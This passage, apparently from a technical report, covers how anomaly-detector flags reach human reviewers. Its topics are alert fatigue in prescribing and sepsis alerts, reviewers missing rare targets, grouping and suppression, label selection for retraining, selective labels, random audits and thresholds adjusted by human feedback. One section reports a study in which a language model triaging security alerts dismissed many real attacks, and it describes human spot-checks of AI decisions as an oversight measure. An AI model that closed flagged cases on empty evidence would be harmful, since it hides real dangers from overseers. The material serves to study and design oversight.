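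A real outbreak causes the same problem, at a time when catching cases matters most. If the number of new cases rises from 10 to 100, 50 of them will cross the stricter threshold, along with 100 ordinary photographs. A list limited to 105 of these 150 flags would include about 35 of the 50 new cases and leave out the other 15.

Fink's limit of ten candidates a night is less risky than a similar limit on patients' photographs would be. Its software scores a star again whenever the telescope returns to it, so a star that misses the list on Monday may make it on Wednesday, while a patient may send only one photograph.

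As a compromise, a service can review a fixed number of flags but also record how many inputs crossed the threshold. A sudden rise in that count is itself a warning, as it was for NASA's ozone team. The service can then bring in more reviewers for a day or work through the leftover flags when fewer new ones are arriving.

### Prescribing alerts

Most research on alert fatigue concerns software that warns doctors about a prescription, such as when two drugs interact. This software uses rules to check for known hazards, not anomalies, but it too interrupts busy people with warnings that are often unimportant. Doctors can usually override, or dismiss, an alert and carry on.

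O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. An older review by van der Sijs and colleagues, cited in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found override rates of 49–96% for drug safety alerts, so there is little sign of improvement.

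Clinicians are often right to override an alert. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers checked 382 medication alerts against medical records and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, so the share among all alerts may be higher. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. They agreed with 68.2% of these decisions, but the remaining 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

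Results for other alerts are much worse. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs that can be dangerous for people with poor kidney function. Reviewers considered only 29.4% of 289 overrides appropriate. Doctors who had received more than 20 of these alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the rest. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. Override rates are therefore a poor guide to how many real hazards doctors miss, and only five of the 44 studies measured what happened to patients.

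Alert fatigue has two common explanations, which call for different remedies. People may get too many alerts to tell the useful ones from the rest, or they may get used to an alert and stop noticing it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The records included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

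Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received one more reminder per visit than their colleagues were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time, which counts against the idea that clinicians got used to them. An earlier study they cite did find such a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts inviting doctors to recruit patients for a trial.

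These are comparisons between clinicians, so they don't prove that cutting reminders would raise acceptance, but they suggest trying that first. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so acceptance had little room to fall.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals use a model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

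The first version performed badly in outside tests. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, from 2021, examined 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was only 0.63, and at the usual threshold it caught 33% of sepsis cases with a precision of 12%. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites these figures as the reason for its own test in two emergency departments. Staff also seem to have found the alerts unreliable. According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023.

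Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. It outperformed the first version at all four. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, its precision was 13–26%, compared with 7–14% for the old model. The threshold needed to catch 60% varied from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

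| System and test | Visits or stays | Share of sepsis caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, 2021 test | 38,455 | 33% | 12% |
| Epic version 2, four health systems | 227,091 | 60% (chosen by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Epic version 2, Tufts hospitals | 31,951 | 62% | 14.5% |
| TREWS, five hospitals | 469,419 | 82% | 38% of evaluated alerts |

The precision figures for Epic count each visit or stay once, even though staff may see an alert every time the score crosses the threshold. When Wong and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours of each score, they found that a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true one.

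Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, made the same comparison at three Tufts hospitals near Boston, where the model ran silently and without local tuning. The model produced 6 false alerts for every true one when evaluated by stay and 24 when evaluated by prediction, and its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Part of the gap comes from an unfair comparison in the by-stay method, which uses the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it, but from the entire stay for everyone else.

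At Tufts, the median time between an alert and the onset of sepsis was about two hours. A 95-minute review queue, like the one in the earlier example, would use up most of that time.

TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins, did better. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it raised 31,591 alerts over two years, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The comparison with Epic is loose, because TREWS's precision was measured by clinicians' own verdicts, while Epic's was measured by applying criteria to the records afterwards. But two features of TREWS should reduce false alerts. It allowed for other illnesses that resemble sepsis, and the version in use at the hospital where the clinicians were interviewed waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone, which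 means fewer interruptions but less warning time.

The evidence that TREWS saves lives is weaker than some accounts suggest. The commentary on Epic's model describes a trial that showed lower mortality, but *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* classes the same research as a non-randomised cohort. The study focused on 6,877 patients whose sepsis TREWS had identified before they received antibiotics, and on whether clinicians had confirmed the alert. Clinicians may confirm alerts sooner when they are less busy or when the case is clearer, and either could affect survival. Among controlled trials of other machine-learning alerts, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* lists one that found shorter stays and lower mortality and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

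### Why people miss rare targets

Reviewers can miss a real case even when it reaches them and they have time to look. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

Psychologists separate two possible causes of missed targets. People might become worse at telling targets from other objects, or they might demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Suppose that ordinary images give a reviewer an average impression of 0 on a scale of suspicion and targets give an average of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who reports anything above 1.5 misses about 7% of targets. If the reviewer raises that threshold to 2.5, the miss rate rises to 31% and false reports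 fall from 7% to 0.6%, even though the reviewer can still tell targets from ordinary images as well as before.

Most of the evidence supports this second cause. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible.

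Reviewers may also miss real cases because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials among 60 people. They attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

In the rash example, 0.8% of flags are real at the looser threshold, which is close to the lowest target rate in Wolfe's experiment. If reviewers missed 30% of the eight real flags, they would recognise five or six in 84 hours of work. The loss could be smaller, because a five-minute investigation is very different from a quick look at a screen, but reviewers could still open a real flag and fail to recognise it.

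Feedback after every image can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments where people learned after each image whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. An escalation team that hears "false alarm" hundreds of times a day is in much the same position. Summaries after a batch of images had no reliable effect, though the evidence for this all came from one publication.

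Wolfe's group has had some success with breaking up long stretches of rare targets with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback. People stayed more willing to report a target after the burst. The rash service could try something similar by adding 50 confirmed past cases to each day's 1,008 flags. This would raise the share of real cases from 0.8% to 5.5% and add about four hours of work. It would also show how many known cases the reviewers miss, although they might find those easier to recognise than something new.

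### Grouping, tiers and suppression

The simplest way to reduce reviewers' workload is to stop showing them the same alert twice. In Ancker's data, about a quarter of the reminders and nearly a third of the drug alerts repeated an earlier one for the same patient within the year. At a cloud-computing company, software that filters out redundant and noisy alerts cut the number on one gaming platform from 300,000 a day to about 15,000, according to *AlertGuardian* (2026). That 95% reduction doesn't show how many real faults were among the roughly 285,000 alerts removed.

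Grouping sepsis alerts can hide useful ones. Many hospitals mute further alerts for a patient for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues estimated that an eight-hour mute would substantially reduce the number of alerts, though precision would stay low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an early false alert, which then muted the useful one. A safer rule would allow another alert if the patient's score had risen clearly since the last one.

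Grouping alerts from different patients can also hide an outbreak. Forty similar rashes from one town may be the best evidence of one, so a system that merges them into a single item should show reviewers the number of cases, with their places and dates. It should also let reviewers open each case, since one of the 40 may be something else.

Labelling alerts by urgency changes how people respond, as *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* found at a specialist hospital. The hospital's system intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. Each tier covered different problems, so the labels explain only part of the gap. Still, doctors ignored almost all the reminders, which made up 42% of all alerts (52,146).

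So putting a flag in the bottom tier is nearly the same as deleting it. A new condition is likely to end up there if the tiers depend on known severity, because nobody yet knows how severe it is. Putting every flag in the top tier isn't a solution either. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* describes an alert so hard to get past that it caused clinically important delays in treatment.

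Suppressing flags with a known harmless cause can save reviewers a lot of work. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,247 security alerts from a four-day attack scenario, of which 225 were related to the attack and 1,022 were harmless. Two detection rules, one for successful email logins and one for generic network events, produced 708 of the harmless alerts and none of the attack alerts, so switching off both would have removed 69% of the harmless alerts at no loss. Switching off a third rule, which reported encrypted connections, would have removed another 273 harmless alerts but also three attack alerts.

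Those figures cover only this one attack. An intruder with a stolen password would also produce a successful email login, and the suppressed rule might have been the only one to record it. The same problem arises in medicine when a patient has both the known cause and the new disease. A filter that drops photographs with pen marks would miss a patient whose doctor had circled a strange rash, and a sepsis model that allows for similar illnesses could miss someone who has both sepsis and one of those illnesses.

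### More reviewers

When reviewers are near full capacity, hiring more people greatly shortens waiting times, even though the number of flags stays the same. At 11.4 flags an hour, a second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the mean wait from 95 minutes to about a minute and a half. Each reviewer would be busy for less than half of the day, so the second wouldn't need to work on the queue full time.

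*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes an emergency department trial that suggests flagging cases to a pharmacist can help patients. The department randomly assigned 598 people with sepsis to standard care or to an early-warning flag that also notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours with standard care. Patients in the flag group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. Because the flag and the pharmacist came together, the trial cannot separate their effects.

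Adding reviewers doesn't make real cases more common among the flags. If ten people share the looser threshold's flags, each will see fewer than one new condition a day among about 100 flags, and will be just as tempted to assume that a flag is nothing. Dividing the flags also makes patterns easier to miss, since two similar rashes may go to different people. The team needs a searchable shared record, or one person who looks for patterns across everyone's cases.

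### A language model as first reviewer

A language model could read every flag and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of doing this on their 1,247 alerts, all using the 2025 model GPT-4.1. For each alert, the model searched the network's records for related activity, then either closed the alert or escalated it to an analyst.

All five approaches dismissed many real attacks, from 40.4% of the attack alerts for the best approach to 70.2% for the worst. The best was also the simplest, with at most three searches and a single decision. Extra checking often made the results worse. One approach had the model write and answer its own verification questions, which corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

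Many of the mistakes followed a search that found nothing. One approach dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no related records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Wuhan's laboratories faced a similar problem when their tests for 26 known pathogens came back negative.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA, using the same model. One agent gathers evidence and commits to an answer, and a second agent, which cannot see the first one's private reasoning, looks for contradictions and missing evidence. A third agent makes the decision or orders another round of searching. The third agent can close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search has been thorough enough. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It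 sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and about 95% of those were real.

If AIDA's error rates were the same on the rash service, it would cut the looser threshold's 1,008 flags to about 20 and keep nearly all of the eight real cases. Reviewers could check these flags in under two hours, finding more new cases in far less time than with the strict threshold.

There are good reasons to doubt that the rates would carry over to the rash flags. The team tested AIDA on the same alerts it had used to study errors before designing the system. Attacks made up 18% of the sample, whereas real cases made up 0.8% of the rash flags, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from just two rules about failed web requests. A search is also likely to find nothing about the first case of a new disease. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4.1, but the rule against treating an empty search as reassurance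 would still be worth keeping.

As with drug reports, people should also read a random sample of what the model dismisses. If the model wrongly closed half of the real rash flags, about four real cases would be among the roughly 1,000 flags it dismissed each day. Someone who read 50 of these a day would spend about four hours on them and find a real case roughly every five days.

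## Which flags should be investigated first, and what do they teach the model?

Inputs with the highest anomaly scores are often artefacts, as the SNAD astronomers found in one of their early searches. Reviewers who can't read every flag usually start with these inputs, but a mildly unusual one can matter far more if it points to a danger that grows while nobody investigates.

A better rule is to investigate a flag when

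p × V > C,

where p is the probability that the flag matters, V is the value of learning this now rather than later, and C is the cost of the review. C includes the reviewer's time and any tests. If reviewers are already busy, it also includes the net value of the case that this one displaces.

V is higher when the evidence will soon disappear, as with a fading supernova, and lower when the event will recur, as the ozone hole did.

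### Two photographs

Suppose the rash service flags two photographs on the same day. One has the highest anomaly score and a bright green cast, probably from a faulty phone camera. The other ranks 90th and shows a blistering rash that looks only slightly unusual, but it is the third such photograph from one school that week.

| | Green photograph | Blistering rash |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by anomaly score | 1st | 90th |
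| Probability that it matters (p) | 0.2% | 2% |
| Value of learning it now (V) | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| p × V | $40 | $2,000 |

Each review costs $10, and the case it displaces has a net value of $50, so C is $60. The rule selects the blistering rash but not the green photograph. On a quiet day, when a review displaces no other case, C would be only $10, and the green photograph would be worth reviewing too.

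These figures are invented, and real ones would be rough guesses. The order of the two photographs is fairly robust, though, because they would tie only if V for the green one reached $1 million. A team can estimate p from how often similar flags have turned out to be real, with the anomaly score as one piece of evidence. V is harder to estimate for a disease nobody has identified, but the team can at least ask how many people may be exposed and whether the evidence will disappear.

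V also includes what the model will learn from the case after an expert confirms it. The top of the anomaly ranking is a poor source of training examples.

### Sasli and Coughlin's experiments

Sasli and Coughlin (2026), in *Anomaly-ranked confirmation slows new-class learning*, hid known classes from a classifier and measured how quickly it learned them back. They used five labelled benchmarks: glitches (bursts of noise) in the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, electrocardiograms (ECGs), light curves of exploding stars and similar events, and two collections of photographs, one of everyday things and one of food. For each hidden class, they did the following:

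1. They trained a classifier on the other classes.
2. They computed the energy score of each member of the hidden class and flagged those above the 99th percentile for known classes.
3. They added some members to the training data as a new class, as if an expert had confirmed them, and retrained the classifier.
4. They measured recognition, the share of the remaining test members that the new classifier identified at a 1% false-alarm rate.

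The members the detector flagged were also the easiest to learn. After one random confirmation, the classifier recognised 69% of flagged glitches and 24% of unflagged ones, and the gap closed only after about 40 confirmations. For the everyday photographs, it recognised 86% of flagged members after one confirmation but only 79% of unflagged members after 40.

This suggests that confirming the top-ranked members wastes labels on examples the classifier would soon have recognised anyway. Sasli and Coughlin tested this on glitches, everyday photographs and ECGs. After ten confirmations, choosing the members with the highest anomaly scores instead of random ones lowered glitch recognition by 0.17 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.24). Recognition was worse for 20 of the 22 glitch classes, all 13 photograph classes and 10 of the 11 ECG classes. About 18 top-ranked confirmations were needed to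 match ten random ones for glitches, and about 19 for ECGs. For photographs, even 20 top-ranked confirmations did worse than five random ones.

For example, suppose a new disease causes blisters in some patients and faint red patches in most. The detector ranks photos of blisters highest, so the first ten confirmed photos all show blisters. The retrained classifier then recognises blisters very well but still classifies the red patches as eczema.

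### Handing selection to the retrained classifier

The detector is useful for finding a new class, which has to happen before anyone can teach it to the model. Sasli and Coughlin therefore tried confirming the two top-ranked members, retraining, and using the retrained classifier to select the rest. The table shows recognition after ten confirmations for eight of the glitch classes and all the photograph and ECG classes.

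| How the ten were chosen | Glitches | Photographs | ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Highest anomaly scores | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Lowest anomaly scores | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Two highest, then random picks from the classifier's alerts | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Two highest, then those the classifier was surest of | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Two highest, then those closest to its threshold | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

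Randomly selecting from the retrained classifier's alerts recovered 63% of the loss for glitches and 72% for photographs, but nothing for ECGs. Selecting the alerts it was most confident about did not help in any system, probably because they resembled the examples it already had. Selecting borderline alerts worked about as well as random selection for photographs and ECGs but less well for glitches, so no single policy was best in all three systems.

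In practice, investigators can't pick random members of a class that hasn't been identified. A second, more realistic experiment mixed the hidden class with known classes and another hidden class, and labels given to inputs from the wrong class counted toward the limit. The fair comparison here is between the highest-scoring inputs and random picks from everything the detector flagged. After ten labels, the two did equally well in both systems tested. After 20, picking the highest-scoring inputs had found more members of the new glitch class (15.6 against 12.9) but produced lower recognition (0.57 against 0.66). For photographs, recognition differed by only 0.02. Letting the classifier choose the inputs worked best, with recognition of 0.68 for glitches and 0.77 for photographs.

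A team with time for only a few investigations therefore loses little by starting at the top of the list. Teams have reason to spread reviews more widely only after an expert has confirmed that a new class exists.

The number of confirmations needed also depends on how closely the new class resembles those the model was trained on. When Sasli and Coughlin replaced the known classes most similar to a hidden glitch with dissimilar ones, the median number needed for 80% recognition fell from 4.3 to 1.6. A new rash that resembles eczema will probably take more confirmed examples than one that resembles nothing in the training set.

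### The electrocardiogram warning

Sasli and Coughlin's ECG results come from an easier test than they had planned. When they trained the detector on all the other known classes, it flagged at most about a tenth of any hidden class. That was too few for the planned comparison, so they built smaller sets, each with normal ECGs and five heart conditions chosen to be very different from one another.

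The classifier identified the known conditions reasonably well, with an average AUROC of 0.855. A hospital that checked only this figure would not learn that its detector might flag ten or fewer of the first 100 patients with a new heart condition. The classifier used 108 summary measurements per recording, so one that used the full signal might detect more.

### Limits of the study

Most importantly, the withheld heart conditions were not truly new classes, since cardiologists had already defined them. The benchmark's labels also stood in for an expert who is never wrong. Reviewers facing a new disease would first have to work out whether ten strange rashes have the same cause. That might be easier with ten striking, similar cases than with ten varied ones, so top-ranked selection may have an advantage that the study could not measure.

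The results for individual classes are also unstable. When the model was retrained on glitches with different random seeds, its recognition of a single class varied with a standard deviation of 0.15. Sasli and Coughlin had required at least 18 of the 22 classes to show a loss with each of two extra seeds, but only 17 did each time. They also predicted that the loss would shrink from five to 20 confirmations, but for glitches it grew. The average loss is more reliable than the results for individual classes or the change with more confirmations.

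An earlier study with a different aim supports the general result. In *AHA*, Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024) wanted a model to separate new kinds of object from noisy pictures of familiar ones. When all 500 labels were used on the images with the highest anomaly scores, the detector missed 8.5% of new objects at a 5% false-alarm rate. It missed 4.7% when half the labels were used to find the score at which new and familiar objects were equally common, and the other half were used on images around that score. With 2,000 labels, the advantage shrank to 0.6 percentage points. New objects made up 30% of the images, far more than in a typical escalation queue, so they were easy to find and the labels could be used to teach the model.

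### When only flagged cases get labels

Whatever the order of review, a system that labels only its own flags never learns about the cases it failed to flag. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes it as

Y = Z × Y*.

In an escalation system, Y* is 1 if a case is real and 0 if not, Z is 1 if someone reviewed it and 0 if not, and Y is the recorded value. A recorded 0 can mean that a reviewer found nothing or that nobody reviewed the case.

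At its looser threshold, the rash service flags eight of each day's ten new cases. If reviewers confirm all eight, the records contain only those eight new cases, so the detector appears to have caught 100%. At the stricter threshold it flags five, and its apparent detection rate is still 100%. Raising the threshold further would not lower that rate.

Selective checking biases averages in the same way. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true outcome equals the score. The true average is 0.5, but if people check everything above 0.5 and almost nothing below it, the average of the checked cases is close to 0.75.

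Retraining on flagged cases can then make the gap harder to notice, because the model gets better at recognising cases like those it already finds. Active Anomaly Discovery, which adjusts its ranking based on astronomers' verdicts, has the same weakness, since the astronomers see only the objects it ranks highest.

The problem can be worse without people. Some detectors update themselves by adding the inputs they rate most ordinary to a store of ordinary examples. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) analyses how a wrongly added input changes the store and so affects the chance that the next addition is also wrong. It proposes judging each addition by a fixed standard that does not depend on what is already in the store.

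### Random audits

The way out is to review some cases that the system did not flag, chosen at random. Suppose reviewers audit n such cases and find nothing. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, as

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were above the limit, the chance of finding nothing in n cases would be below 5%. For 300 cases, the limit is 0.99%. A common shortcut, the "rule of 3", divides 3 by n and gives nearly the same answer. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety for reactions that never appeared in trials.

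| Highest rate consistent with finding nothing | Cases to audit | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

Finding one real case among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If reviewers missed 30% of the real cases they audited, finding none in 300 would show only that the rate was below about 1.4%.

The audit's 1% is an upper limit on the share of unflagged photographs that show a new condition. The rash service leaves about 99,000 photographs unflagged each day, so that limit would allow up to 990 missed cases a day, when the true number is two. Reviewers would have to read about 50,000 unflagged photographs to expect to find one missed case.

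To put an upper bound on the share of real cases the detector misses, the service needs a sample of real cases found some other way, such as through biopsies. If the sample has 300 cases and the detector flags all of them, its miss rate is probably below 1%. No such sample exists for a disease that is still unknown. The closest substitute is a set of known conditions left out of the training data, which has the same limitation as Sasli and Coughlin's hidden classes.

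Auditing dismissed flags finds many more real cases per hour than auditing unflagged photographs. In the earlier example, where a language model wrongly dismissed four real cases among about 1,000 flags, auditing dismissed flags would find roughly 200 times as many.

A service can also audit some groups more heavily than others, as long as it corrects for this. Suppose it reviews one in ten of the 5,000 photographs just below the threshold and one in 1,000 of the remaining 94,000. That is about 594 photographs, or 50 hours of work. To estimate the total number of real cases, it counts each one found in the first group as ten and each one found in the second as 1,000. The estimate is right on average, but a single find in the second group would add 1,000 to it.

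*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on statistical research that relies on AI-assigned labels, warns that the common practice of checking only flagged records misses the errors that matter most in such research. It recommends that a person read every record the model flagged or found ambiguous, every record where another field contradicts the model, and a random sample of the rest. For the rash service, the second group would include photographs that the model labeled eczema but the patient's doctor recorded as something else. The paper's audit method gives no verdict when there are too few misses to judge from, as in a trial audit of 400 records that contained only four misses.

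### Thresholds that learn from reviewers

Reviewers' labels can also correct the threshold, which may not work as intended if it was set before deployment. In the *Self-Poisoning* paper's tests, detectors calibrated on training data produced almost twice the intended false-alarm rate.

*Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human-in-the-Loop* (Lin, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2022) describes an early method that moves the threshold after each mistake. The system flags more inputs after it misses a novel one and fewer after it flags an ordinary one. Asking a person only about inputs close to the threshold gave the same long-run error rate as asking about every input. With the energy score, this required labels for 13% of inputs. But the method has no guarantee, and nobody checks novel inputs that the system confidently accepts.

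*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) closes that gap with random checks. Experts label every flagged input and a random 20% of the others, and each novel input found in the 20% counts five times. The system uses these labels to estimate the share of novel inputs it misses, then picks the threshold that flags the fewest inputs while keeping that estimate, plus a margin for uncertainty, below 5%. As long as the kinds of novel input don't change, the method provably stays under the limit with high probability.

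The drawback is that people must review every input for a long time at the start. This initial review took 1,770 inputs when 20% were novel and 14,167 when 2.5% were, which in both cases is about 354 novel inputs. If the rash service also needed 354 novel inputs, its staff would have to review 3.5 million photographs first, or 35 days' worth.

Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, use the same labels to retrain the anomaly score as well as the threshold. On a standard set of small photographs, this eventually let the system pass over 40% more ordinary inputs without review than adjusting the threshold alone, while missing no more than 5% of novel ones. When harder novel inputs replaced the old ones, misses rose above 5% for a while. In one test they rose further than with the threshold-only method, because the new score had been tuned to the old kind of novelty. This is a serious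 drawback for an escalation system, since the next discovery may be very different from the last.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general method. People check every AI decision whose confidence is below a threshold and spot-check the rest at random. The aim is to let no more than a chosen share of the AI's errors escape review. If that share is 10% and the spot-check rate is 5%, an error found by a spot check raises the threshold 170 times as far as an error found below the threshold lowers it. The increase is so much larger because each error found by a spot check represents about 20 that nobody saw.

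The guarantee needs no assumptions about the data, but it is weak when errors are rare. The gap between the target and the actual share of escaped errors is at most

(1/η + 1/γ)/n,

where η is the step size, γ is the spot-check rate and n is the expected number of errors so far. With η and γ both at 0.05, this is 40/n. If each new rash counts as one error, the service has ten a day, so after four days the limit is 100 percentage points and guarantees nothing. After 100 days it is four points. Gibbs and colleagues offer a version for rare errors that instead limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions. That would be little comfort here, because a service that missed all ten new rashes among 100,000 photographs would have an error rate of only 0.01%.

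*CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the detector unchanged and stores the cases physicians have labelled. When a new image arrives, the system adjusts the image's anomaly score according to whether it looks more like a stored ordinary case or a stored novel one. Physicians label at most 5% of images, chosen from those the detector only just accepts as ordinary. In tests on four medical datasets, with existing labels in place of physicians, the average miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 72.6% to 60.3%.

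Most of that gain came from storing the labels rather than from choosing borderline cases, since random selection with the same storage reached 62.5%. Random selection did better on one of the two tissue-slide datasets. Compared with using no labels, the full method cut the miss rate from 85% to 68% on one of the two skin datasets, but only from 76% to 74% on the other, which had 158 unseen conditions.

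| Method | What people label | What the labels change |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Inputs near the threshold | Threshold |
| Vishwakarma and colleagues | All flags and a random 20% of the rest | Threshold |
| Yamada and colleagues | All flags and a random 20% of the rest | Threshold and anomaly score |
| Gibbs and colleagues | All low-confidence decisions and a random share of the rest | Threshold |
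| Ye and colleagues | Up to 5% of inputs, just on the ordinary side | Scores of similar inputs later |

For an escalation system, the three methods with random checks are the safest starting point because they can reveal anomalies the detector misses. All three depend on the reviewer's label being correct, which is least likely for a condition nobody has seen before.

### Exceptions defined by past errors

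*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) argues that training a second model on the first model's past mistakes, so that it can predict new ones, is an unreliable way to choose inputs for review because what counts as an exception changes when the data change.

The main evidence comes from a model that predicts film ratings. Doku called a rating an exception if the model's error on it was large enough to fall in the top 5% of errors on the training data, then trained a classifier to recognise exceptions. The classifier's AUROC was about 0.71 on the training data but only 0.61 to 0.62 on later ratings, new users and new films. On that new data, 14% to 16% of ratings were exceptions, compared with 5% of the training data.

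Doku distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty: structural, which comes from missing data, and contextual, which comes from changed circumstances. For new users, setting aside predictions about films with few ratings steadily reduced the average error. For later ratings, the same approach helped until it had set aside 10% of predictions, then raised the average error above its starting level. A film with thousands of old ratings looks safe even if tastes have changed. Similarly, training a skin classifier on thousands of eczema photographs does not protect against errors if a new disease that looks like eczema starts to spread.

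The evidence against learning from past errors is weaker than Doku suggests. The rating model had been fitted to the training data, so its errors were bound to be smaller there than on new data. This probably explains part of the jump from 5%. The exception classifier was also weak from the start. In the same test on later ratings, a model trained to predict large errors helped. Setting aside the 25% of predictions it scored as least reliable cut the average error from 1.027 to 1.016, while random removal made no difference. Measuring disagreement among five copies of the rating model worked better, reducing the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

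The argument does support keeping an expert's finding separate from the model's mistake. If a dermatologist establishes that a rash is a new condition, that remains true after engineers retrain the classifier, but the label "photograph the model got wrong" may be out of date.

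## When should a deployed model reject, defer or escalate?

A system can protect the current patient and still learn from the case. It withholds its answer immediately, a clinician decides on treatment, and a copy of the case enters an investigation queue. Because the patient doesn't have to wait for the investigation, it can take longer than a treatment decision would allow.

### One X-ray, from flag to report

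Suppose a group of hospitals uses software that checks 400 chest X-rays a day for pneumonia, tumours and other common conditions. Its anomaly detector flags about two a day. One Monday it flags the X-ray of a 38-year-old man with a cough.

The software withholds all its predictions for this image, including the confident ones, and shows the radiologist a message that it has not assessed the image for any condition. Jabbour's experiment with clinicians suggests that showing only some of the predictions would be riskier. The radiologist reads the X-ray within the hour and suspects an unusual infection, and the man's doctor starts treatment.

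Meanwhile, the software copies the case to the queue, with:

- the original image file from the scanner
- the scanner's model and settings, and the software version
- the anomaly score and that day's threshold
- the predictions that the software withheld
- the radiologist's report and, later, the final diagnosis
- the patient's age, the week of the scan, and a code instead of a name

Only the hospital can link the code to the patient. The original image is the most important item because the team can score it again with a better detector.

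One named radiologist is responsible for the queue, and a deputy covers her holidays. She has two working days to take a first look at each case and 14 days to record an outcome. If she misses either deadline, the case goes to the medical director. Without a named owner, there could be nobody responsible for comparing cases, as apparently happened at the genomics company BGI.

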